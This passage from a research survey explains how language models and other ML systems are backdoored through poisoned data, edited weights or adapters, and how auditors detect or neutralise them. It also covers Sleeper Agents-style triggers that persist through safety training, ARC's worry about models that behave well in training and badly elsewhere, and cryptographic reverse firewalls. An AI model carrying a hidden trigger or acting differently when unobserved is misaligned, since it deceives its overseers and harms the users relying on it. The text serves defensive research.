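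Consider what the saboteur has done. They put labelled examples into a training procedure and got back a model that gives the chosen output if, and almost only if, V classifies the input as a trigger. Anyone can use this model to predict V, so the training procedure is an algorithm for learning V from examples. If the model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, its predictions are wrong with probability

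ε₁ × Pr[trigger] + ε₀ × Pr[not a trigger]

If ε₁ = 5%, ε₀ = 1% and half the inputs are triggers, the overall error rate is 3%. A defender who runs the same procedure on their own examples can expect the same accuracy.

The argument also works in reverse. If no feasible algorithm can learn V, then no feasible poisoning can install it. Making V depend on a secret key doesn't help the saboteur. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it there. Otherwise, the key can have reached the weights only through the labels, and the argument applies as before.

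This is close to a tautology in hindsight, but it rules out something that had seemed possible. A poisoned dataset of this kind cannot give a model a working trigger rule that is as hard to reconstruct as a digital signature is to forge.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The saboteur trained each model to print a fixed hostile sentence when it saw a trigger. The defender trained another copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. In one experiment, inputs were lists of 16 numbers and the saboteur always had a secret key. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Another experiment used three backdoors from earlier research. The table gives the results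 with 10,000 triggers, on inputs that neither side had seen in training, where guessing scores 50%.

| Trigger rule | Saboteur's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the saboteur's models scored 82–87% on their training examples. They had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule, so the backdoor failed on new inputs. The defender's models also failed on new inputs. This experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the hard rule. Another algorithm might, because a list of 16 numbers is too short for the rule to be cryptographically secure.

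A further experiment used rules that require between one and ten secret strings to appear together. Kaneko measured how many examples the saboteur and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, using sample sizes that rose in steps of about three. The defender needed either the same number as the saboteur or one step more.

### Where the defender gets the examples

In most of these tests, the defender started with correctly labelled triggers, which a real auditor may find very hard to get. Anyone who can run the model can label an input by seeing how the model responds, but random inputs will almost never be triggers. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after an attack, but a saboteur who uses the backdoor once, against one target, may leave very little to investigate.

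Kaneko also tried the several-strings experiment with a defender who had no such examples. This defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, then labelled them by running the model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also knew the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which made the search considerably easier. An auditor looking for a model that sometimes writes subtly insecure code would have no such sentence to search for, and might not recognise the behaviour after triggering it.

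The theorem covers only reconstruction. It gives no method for deciding whether a model has a backdoor or for removing one. It also doesn't cover a saboteur who tampers with the training randomness or the weights, or who crafts training inputs around the secret. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than the labels, though no known attack has achieved cryptographic strength through crafted training inputs.

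The result therefore helps most against outsiders who slip text into public training data, and much less against a model's own publisher.

### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this task as a game. Their work came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, and has four steps:

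1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

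The defender can read the function in full, and the attacker knows the defender's method. A class of functions is defensible if some method lets the defender win almost every time.

The defender's ability to detect a backdoor depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two loan classifiers that disagree about a single applicant and treat either one as the honest model and the other as the backdoored one. The defender could not tell from the classifiers which was which.

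With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by retraining. They label a modest number of random inputs with the suspect function, train a fresh model on them, and record its prediction for the input being tested. They repeat this many times with new samples and take the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's output, they reject the input.

The samples have to be small enough that they probably contain no altered inputs, but large enough to learn from. A sample of m = 1/(5ε) inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing none on which f* differs from f. The best learning methods have an error rate of at most VC/m = 5 × VC × ε, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class includes a function for every possible combination of answers. For rules that approve everyone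 above some income, it is 1, because no such rule can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. For neural networks, VC is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. For a network with a billion parameters, this defence therefore works only if the sabotage affects far fewer than one input in a billion. A careful saboteur would affect that few anyway, to avoid triggering the backdoor by accident. If ε is larger, the attacker can find a set of inputs for which models in the class can give any combination of answers, and change the answer to just one input. The defender then can't infer the correct answer to that input from the answers to the others.

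The result is less encouraging for defenders with realistic computing power. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, by the same retraining and voting. But the class of all circuits of reasonable size cannot, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses two obfuscated circuits that differ only on the trigger, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. ARC notes that circuits of reasonable size are about as expressive as neural networks, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every possible network. However, the honest function in this proof is also obfuscated, as in the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precisely constructed function.

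Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, each depending on the previous answers, and the end of each branch gives an output. If every input is equally likely, a fraction 1/2^k of inputs follow any given branch with k questions. In a tree with 1,000 branches, the chance that a random input follows a branch with 30 or more questions is therefore less than about one in a million.

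Suppose the attacker may change the model's answer on at most one input in 2^60. Any input that follows the trigger's branch in both the honest and the backdoored tree also gets a different answer from each. To keep these inputs that rare, the two branches must contain at least 60 questions between them. The trigger was chosen at random, so the honest branch almost certainly has fewer than 30 questions, and the backdoored one must then have more than 30. The defender only has to count the questions each input meets and reject any input that meets too many.

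This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no retraining. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its output. They would like to find such a defence for richer classes, and leave open whether shallow circuits are efficiently defensible. Those circuits are a good test case because, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them, so retraining cannot serve as the defence.

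The game models sabotage only loosely because its trigger is random. It fits a saboteur who must prepare a method before learning which customer or target it must work for. But many saboteurs can choose a convenient trigger first and build the model around it, and then the guarantee no longer applies. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles, so that nature sets the task and the attacker chooses the input. The defender must give a reliable answer but need not decide whether the input is a trigger, and the guarantees hold only when the true answers follow a fairly simple pattern.

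ARC was instead worried about a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. Such a model resembles a backdoored one, though no saboteur designed it. ARC doubts that retraining would help, because the new model might learn the same behaviour. It sees more promise in giving the defender information about how the model was produced. For instance, in the proof about circuits, a defender with the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily spot the trigger.

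### What the proofs allow

The table lists the main results by the channel the saboteur uses. All the limits on feasible auditors rely on assumptions about hard problems.

| Tampering channel | What the auditor has | What is provably possible |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | The training procedure and as many labelled examples as the saboteur used | Reconstructing the trigger rule as accurately as the saboteur installed it (Kaneko) |
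| Poisoned data, with nothing known about the attack | The full training set and the distribution of clean examples | No universal detector, except when there are very few possible examples (Pichler and colleagues) |
| Training inputs crafted around the secret | White-box access | No proof either way: Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply, and no known attack has achieved cryptographic strength |
| Training randomness, in Random Fourier Features networks | White-box access, the training data and the random numbers | No feasible way to decide whether a backdoor exists, but one altered input and its original reveal the key (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
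| Randomness of a fixed first layer that compresses its input | White-box access and unlimited computing | Only a small advantage over guessing, if the compression is extreme (Bogdanov and colleagues) |
| Direct changes that add a signature checker to any classifier | Black-box access | No feasible way to decide whether a backdoor exists; even with white-box access, no feasible way to find a trigger (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
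| Direct changes to a trained image classifier | White-box access | Telling it from noisy versions of the clean classifier is at least as hard as sparse PCA (Choudhary and colleagues) |
| Direct choice of the whole function, with a random trigger | White-box access and the input to be judged | Recognising the trigger efficiently if the class is efficiently learnable, or for decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, but not for circuits in general (Christiano and colleagues) |

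## What have tests on language models found?

The theorems about hidden backdoors mostly concern small or specially built networks, so most of the evidence on language models comes from experiments. Researchers usually plant a backdoor themselves and then test whether a defence can find or remove it. They therefore know which models have backdoors, but they test only backdoors they have thought of, and usually in fairly small models.

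### Behaviour that survived safety training

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. With the trigger, some models replied with a fixed hostile sentence and others wrote insecure code. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them). According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of this removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

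That result applies to ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that more specialised training has since had some success at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

Anthropic's follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* had a more encouraging result. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. Anthropic built the probes from a few generic questions that gave no hint of the trigger, and they detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a random triggered prompt and a random normal one, a probe would rate the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time.

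But a probe can respond to a trigger only when the prompt contains one. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an auditor is unlikely to have prompts that set off the backdoor. A probe could therefore work well for monitoring a model in use, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to download one.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights). The larger models had trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. They would have been much harder to poison than the small ones if an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data rather than a roughly fixed number of documents. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish,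 though, and a subtler behaviour might need more examples.

### Scanning for memorised poison

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that poisoned models memorise the poison especially well. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. In one test, the researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that these outputs closely matched most often all contained the trigger.

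Their scanner looks for strings that keep recurring in such outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger. Real triggers leave measurable signs. One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word in a prompt influences the processing of the others. In a poisoned model, the trigger tends to be nearly cut off from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable, because the trigger steers the model toward the response the saboteur chose.

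The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it will often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time. A nearly correct digital signature, by contrast, is as useless as a random one. Backdoors that a model learns from examples seem to be much less exact than the ones in the proofs, which helps auditors. Kaneko's experiments, in which fine-tuning failed to install a rule that was hard to learn, also suggest this.

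The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports 47 poisoned models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

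Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false alarm rate matters on a site like Hugging Face, where presumably almost every model is clean. Suppose 10 models out of 10,000 contain backdoors, and a scanner flags 88% of those and only 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

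Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that give a fixed response and may miss some other kinds. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. A saboteur could also try to train a model not to respond to partial triggers. Some backdoored models also leak less of their poisoned training data than others. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own.

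### Looking for what a clean model lacks

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model acquires the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and looks for those on which they still differ. Prompts merely related to the trigger also tend to produce differences, which can help the auditor find it.

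They tried this on four backdoors they had planted in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and on four from other researchers. For each suspect model, they ranked the same 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. The top ten places in the rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 means that the most relevant groups are at the top in the right order. A random order scores about 0.02.

The test was somewhat easier than a real audit, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to contain such prompts anyway, which is reasonable for a trigger about a popular subject but less so for an obscure one. The method also doesn't determine whether the model as a whole is clean. Some group of prompts will rank first even if it is, so the auditor has to decide whether the top group indicates a backdoor.

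*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* is a benchmark that compares detection methods on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade them. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. The searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Clean models have jailbreaks too, just as clean image classifiers have adversarial examples, so finding one is very weak evidence of sabotage.

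An auditor who knows what a backdoor does may still struggle to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with this knowledge and looked for triggers that were circumstances described in the prompt rather than fixed strings of characters. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Edited weights and add-ons

A saboteur who can change the weights directly doesn't need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published in November, describes a backdoor that requires editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. The target was an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running commands on a computer. When the trigger appears, the agent runs the attacker's command with whatever permissions it has. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports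 that the agent can otherwise pass standard safety evaluations, and that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. An intruder could get the necessary access through a compromised account or storage system, so companies that build their own models are also exposed.

Someone who has the original weights can spot these edits fairly easily, because the technique tends to make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft found that leading AI agents can notice such anomalies if asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original for comparison. It recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. It also recommends testing for hidden triggers, limiting what agents may do, running the code they write in isolation, and having a person approve risky actions.

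This supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct changes leave traces for anyone with a saved copy. But a company that starts from a poisoned checkpoint (a saved version of a model) has no clean copy. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, examines how poisoned checkpoints and datasets can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

Clearing a model of suspicion is very hard without a clean copy to compare it with. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that can work without one on 22 model files, five of which had backdoors planted for the study. The scanner labelled four of these five "backdoored" and the other "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so although it never called a clean file backdoored, it couldn't clear any of them. The scanner was developed using these files,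 so it may well do worse on unfamiliar models.

People often adapt an open-weight model by downloading a small file of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Adapters should be easier to deal with than whole models because, as Tanveer notes, a separate file is easier to inspect and remove. Users lose that advantage if someone merges the adapter into the base weights and publishes only the merged model.

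Comparing a model with its original also reveals changes that have nothing to do with backdoors. Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Each differs from its original, whether or not it also contains a backdoor. With these models in mind, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) to switch off backdoors without finding the triggers. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. They tested it on 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters, all known to have backdoors, so the experiment measured removal but not false alarms.

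Harabor and colleagues first built the pattern from the six questions Anthropic had used for its probes, and it worked no better than a random pattern. No single adjustment to the activations disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A pattern based on the trigger did better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. Evidently, activations that reveal a backdoor can't always be used to control it. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a "repaired" model may be worse than its scores suggest.

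### Does Qwen3-Coder write worse code for Americans?

In October 2026, the company Hirundo tested the unmodified release of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). Hirundo asked the model many times to build the same web service, changing only the description of the customer. Users of the service sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark.

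Hirundo found that apps Qwen3-Coder wrote for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps it wrote for "a Chinese defense contractor". Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, and others reported this relative increase. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%, a gap of 11 percentage points. Hirundo also found that when the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong, the share of apps that exposed all users' secrets to anyone logged in was 28% higher. Adding an instruction to write secure code didn't help. With it, the share of hackable apps was 27% higher for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

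Hirundo asked for 190 apps per contractor. If each app counts as an independent sample, the margin of error on the 11-point gap is almost 10 points either way, so the true gap could be about 1 to 21 points. Hirundo also compared several customers and two kinds of flaw, which makes it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance. Three gaps in the same direction are less likely to be due to chance, but they all come from one model building one kind of app.

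Other companies had already reported similar patterns. Luria cites CrowdStrike's finding that mentioning Tibet in a request raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three of them produced less secure code when the prompt named the US government as the customer. It measured a 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder, far above Hirundo's 19%. Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit, which may explain part of the difference. A gap this large suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it.

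Hirundo ran the model itself, so no hidden instruction on Alibaba's servers can explain the gaps. It then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and all three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model produced working apps as often as the original. Hirundo promotes this procedure commercially, so it has an interest in the result, but it published the altered model for others to test.

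Luria leaves open why the original model behaves this way. The disappearance of the gaps seems to fit an accident at least as well as sabotage. If Alibaba trained the model to take the Party's side on political questions, the model may have learned a general association between certain groups and unfavourable answers, which then unintentionally carried over into its code. If someone had separately trained the model to write flawed code for Americans, removing its political slant would not obviously remove that behaviour too, though the procedure might have disrupted both.

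Researchers could train a similar model on the political material alone, with no deliberately flawed code. If the same gap appeared, sabotage would not be needed to explain it. They could also give the same requests to American and European models. If those models also wrote worse code for the US contractor than for the Chinese one, Chinese politics could hardly be the reason. Alibaba could release its training data and checkpoints, which would show whether the data paired particular customers with flawed code and when the gap first appeared.

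The flaws are some evidence against a careful saboteur. Standard exploits can find them, so any criminal can use them, and 59% of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable too. A state seeking a NOBUS weakness would want something much more selective. A cruder saboteur might settle for a small statistical effect because it would be easy to deny. Behavioural tests can make one explanation much more likely than the other, but as with Dual EC, proving intent would probably take documents or testimony.

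### Has anyone found a real backdoor?

None of these studies shows that a widely used released model contains a backdoor planted by its publisher. The Qwen3-Coder finding comes closest, but it lacks evidence of intent. Some Chinese models also censor their answers on politically sensitive subjects, and the method of Haselhorst and colleagues picked out such subjects in Qwen2.5. This censorship is conditional and may well be deliberate, but anyone can trigger it by asking the right question, so it isn't a backdoor that only someone with a secret can use.

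Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny the Liberator, an outsider to DeepSeek, "successfully backdoored" its R1 model in 2025 through text in public code repositories. They present this as fact in their executive summary but describe no test there that would establish it. To confirm it, someone would have to show that the text was in R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not released, and that the model would have behaved differently without it.

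Because R1's weights are public, anyone can run the model offline and check whether the claimed trigger works. Testing offline would rule out the possibility that a chatbot with web search found the text while answering. Even if the trigger worked, that wouldn't prove the text had poisoned the model, since many jailbreaks work on models that have never seen them. The finding about 250 documents makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

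Mithril Security's altered model was only a demonstration. The fake OpenAI release of 2026 did its harm through a script, not through the model's weights.

Servers often process several users' requests together, in a batch, to make better use of their hardware. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* shows how a saboteur could exploit this to steal or control other users' answers by changing a model's architecture, the structure of its computation. It also presents a way to prove that one user's input cannot affect another's output. When the researchers applied this check to models on Hugging Face, they found more than 200 that leaked information between users. The cause was dynamic quantization, a method of rounding numbers to save computing, and the researchers describe the leaks as unintended. The check looks for a path between users, so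 it would find one whether or not somebody had put it there on purpose.

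## Can a system be made safe without finding the backdoor?

Someone who can't tell whether a saboteur has altered their computer can still change the messages that enter and leave it. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), worked out when this is enough to protect the user, however badly the computer behaves. They put a second device, the reverse firewall, between the computer and the outside world, where it modifies messages in both directions. Unlike an ordinary firewall, which protects a computer from outsiders, it protects users from their own computer.

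A good reverse firewall meets three requirements:

- The protocol still works. If the computer is honest, adding the firewall breaks nothing.
- The user stays secure. Whatever the computer does, the user keeps every guarantee that the protocol gives to someone with an honest computer.
- Nothing leaks. Whatever the computer does, it can't pass information to outsiders through the firewall.

The third requirement is defined by a guessing game, much like the surveillance game of Bellare and colleagues. The saboteur designs a tampered computer, watches the traffic that leaves the firewall, and guesses whether that computer or an honest one is behind it. The firewall meets the requirement if the saboteur can't guess noticeably better than chance.

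A firewall can meet the second requirement but fail the third. In a commitment scheme, a sender fixes a value now and reveals it later. A firewall can keep the value hidden until then. But a sabotaged computer can encode a secret in the value, and the firewall has to let the receiver read it because the protocol requires the value to be revealed.

### Overwriting the random number

The simplest reverse firewall works on public-key encryption of a kind that Taher ElGamal proposed. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, and everyone knows a base g. Bob has a private key x and publishes h = g^x. To send him a message m, Alice's computer picks a random r and sends the pair

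(g^r, m × h^r)

Bob raises the first number to the power x, which gives him h^r, and divides the second number by it to get m.

A sabotaged computer can leak secrets through its choice of r, for example by trying different values until the first number happens to be even for a 0 or odd for a 1. The firewall prevents this by picking its own random number t and multiplying the pair by g^t and h^t:

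(g^r × g^t, m × h^r × h^t) = (g^(r+t), m × h^(r+t))

The result is a valid encryption of the same message, with r + t in place of r. Because t is uniformly random, r + t is too, whatever r was.

Here is the calculation with small numbers. Let p = 23 and g = 2, whose powers take 11 different values before they repeat. Bob's private key is 3, so h = 2³ = 8. Alice wants to send the message 9, and her sabotaged computer picks r = 4 to make the first number even. It sends (16, 18). The firewall picks t = 3, multiplies the first number by 2³ = 8 and the second by 8³ = 6 (mod 23), and sends (13, 16). The first number is now odd, and depending on t, it could equally well have been any of the 11 values. Bob computes 13³ = 12 (mod 23), divides 16 by 12 (mod 23), and gets Alice's message, 9.

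The firewall uses only Bob's public key, so it holds no secret to steal. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz trust it no more than they trust the network itself. If a saboteur controls the firewall but Alice's computer is honest, the firewall is equivalent to any other attacker on the network, which encryption is designed to withstand. Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls*, add the condition that the original protocol must be secure against attackers who alter messages, not only those who listen. The simple scheme above doesn't meet that condition, because anyone on the network can multiply the message by a number of their choice.

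A company can also place several firewalls from different suppliers in a row. Each adds its own t, and the protection works as long as at least one firewall is honest.

A reverse firewall leaves the randomness in encryption but makes sure that some of it comes from outside the suspect machine. The defence with unique ciphertexts instead takes away the sender's freedom to choose. That defence isn't available for public-key encryption, which needs randomness because an eavesdropper could otherwise encrypt "yes" and "no" with Bob's public key and see which result matches the intercepted ciphertext.

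### What gets past the firewall

Public-key arithmetic is slow, so most software uses it only to send a short symmetric key and then encrypts the message with that key. The simple firewall fails here because a sabotaged computer can pick a symmetric key that the saboteur already knows, and re-randomising the public-key part doesn't change that key. To prevent this, the firewall would have to convert the message's ciphertext from one symmetric key to another without knowing either. Dodis and colleagues show that any symmetric scheme that allows this could also serve as public-key encryption, so it can't be any faster.

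Their alternative is for Alice and Bob to create the key together. In the usual method, Alice sends g^a, Bob sends g^b, and both compute the key g^(ab). But Bob's computer sees Alice's number before it sends its own, so a sabotaged one can try values of b until the key starts with a zero. To prevent this, Bob's computer has to commit to its number before seeing Alice's, in a form that the firewall can re-randomise. The full protocol, which also withstands attackers who alter messages, takes four messages and a small fixed number of public-key operations. Dodis and colleagues think it is efficient enough for everyday use.

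Firewalls that only rewrite messages don't stop leaks through timing. A real firewall would also have to forward messages on a fixed schedule.

Many designs also assume that the tampered computer still does its job, so that the protocol keeps working. *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, describes this assumption as typical. As with the decryptability rule, a saboteur can exploit rare exceptions. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give an example in which Alice holds two messages and Bob may receive whichever one he chooses, but must learn nothing about the other. Alice's tampered computer behaves perfectly unless Bob's opening message equals one particular value, in which case it replies with a combination of both messages. An honest Bob would almost never send that value, but a dishonest Bob who knows about the tampering can send it at once.

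The proposed remedy is to re-randomise Bob's messages before they reach Alice's computer. If Bob sends the trigger, the computer receives a different message with the same meaning, so nobody has to know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

### Two generators that can't confer

A user can also build a system from several suspect parts. *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs* describes a model in which the saboteur supplies every component of an algorithm and a watchdog tests each one separately. The random number generator remains the weak point. Hashing its output doesn't fix this, because a sabotaged generator can compute the hash itself and keep drawing numbers until the hash suits the saboteur.

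If a hash combines the outputs of two generators that have no access to each other's output, neither generator can steer the result, even if the same saboteur built both. Russell, Tang and colleagues used this approach in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, their paper on encryption that stays secure when a saboteur has subverted its algorithms.

The user has to keep the two generators apart and make sure that the step combining them has not been sabotaged. This is easier with two separate chips than with two routines in one program. In Juniper's ScreenOS, two routines shared a counter and a storage area, which was enough to disable the second safeguard.

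Russell and colleagues also proposed a simpler combination, which takes a single bit from each of many generators and joins the bits together. *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) shows that this fails for generators that remember their state from one output to the next, as practical ones do, and that adding more generators doesn't help. The counterexample is a version of Dual EC that releases its output one bit at a time. The saboteur collects the bits from each copy until they have its full output, then attacks that copy in the usual way.

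### Cleaning up a suspect generator

Sometimes someone has to use a suspect generator because a standard requires it or it is sealed inside a chip. In *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (2015), Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues studied whether processing the generator's output can make it safe. They call the processing step an immunizer. Hashing is the obvious candidate, and it would stop the known attack on Dual EC because that attack needs the raw output.

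But a saboteur who knows in advance which hash function people will use can design a different generator that provably leaks its internal state, one bit at a time, through the hashed outputs. It can do so even if the hash function is ideal and the user also throws away part of each result. The leak works much like the attack on randomised encryption, in which the subverted software chose among valid ciphertexts.

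The remedy is to add a salt, a random value that goes into the hash along with the generator's output. The user must choose the salt after the saboteur has finished designing the generator. The salt can then be made public, because the saboteur can no longer adapt the design to it.

This was hard to prove because the saboteur has the backdoor key and may be able to predict much of the generator's output, even though the public can't. Dodis and colleagues based their proof on how rarely outputs repeat. If the generator often gave the same output from different random seeds, the public would notice, so a generator that passes public tests must rarely do so. That limits how well even the saboteur can guess an output before seeing any of the generator's outputs. The proof treats the hash function as ideal, though a second version instead makes a strong assumption about real hash functions.

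It isn't always clear who should choose the salt, or how everyone would agree on it. Ball and colleagues therefore looked at using no salt and instead combining the outputs of two copies of the suspect generator, run from independent seeds. The method that takes the least computation is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Under an assumption about a problem in coding theory, XOR isn't safe, because a saboteur can build a generator whose outputs are secretly encryptions of zero, in a scheme where anyone with the key can still recognise the XOR of two such encryptions.

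Hashing the two outputs together works if the hash function is ideal and both seeds are honestly generated, even against a saboteur who has spent unlimited time studying that function beforehand. Ball and colleagues also prove that the usual methods can't establish the security of this defence from any standard, testable assumption, at least for a large class of combining functions that includes all cryptographic hash functions. The same limit applies to the salted hash. They think that good immunizers probably exist and can be efficient, but that users will have to accept them without a proof of the usual kind. The saboteur may also have more options than the 2015 paper assumed, since *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) showed that generators can have stronger backdoors than the earlier paper considered.

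### Asking a model a different question

Re-randomising a message before a suspect machine processes it also works for some AI models. The idea comes from 1980s research on getting correct answers from faulty programs.

Suppose the right answer to every question x is a linear function f(x), which here means that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). A supplier provides a model that is correct on 99% of inputs and wrong on the other 1%, which the supplier chose. To learn f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

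f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

Taken separately, x + r and r are each completely random inputs, so each answer is wrong with probability 1%. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%, so the result is right at least 98% of the time. This holds for every x, including those for which the model always gives the wrong answer when given x directly.

For example, let the correct answer f(x) be the last three digits of 7x, for x from 0 to 999. The saboteur has corrupted the model's answers on ten inputs, including 500. A user who wants f(500) picks r = 123 and runs the model on 500 + r = 623 and on 123. It returns 361 and 861. Subtracting gives −500, and adding 1,000 to return to the range gives 500. This is correct, since 7 × 500 = 3,500, and the user got it without running the model on 500.

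Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors much rarer. The chance of a wrong majority is at most about 0.12% with three repetitions, and about one in 37 million with eleven, which take 22 questions. A saboteur who knows the whole method in advance still can't know r.

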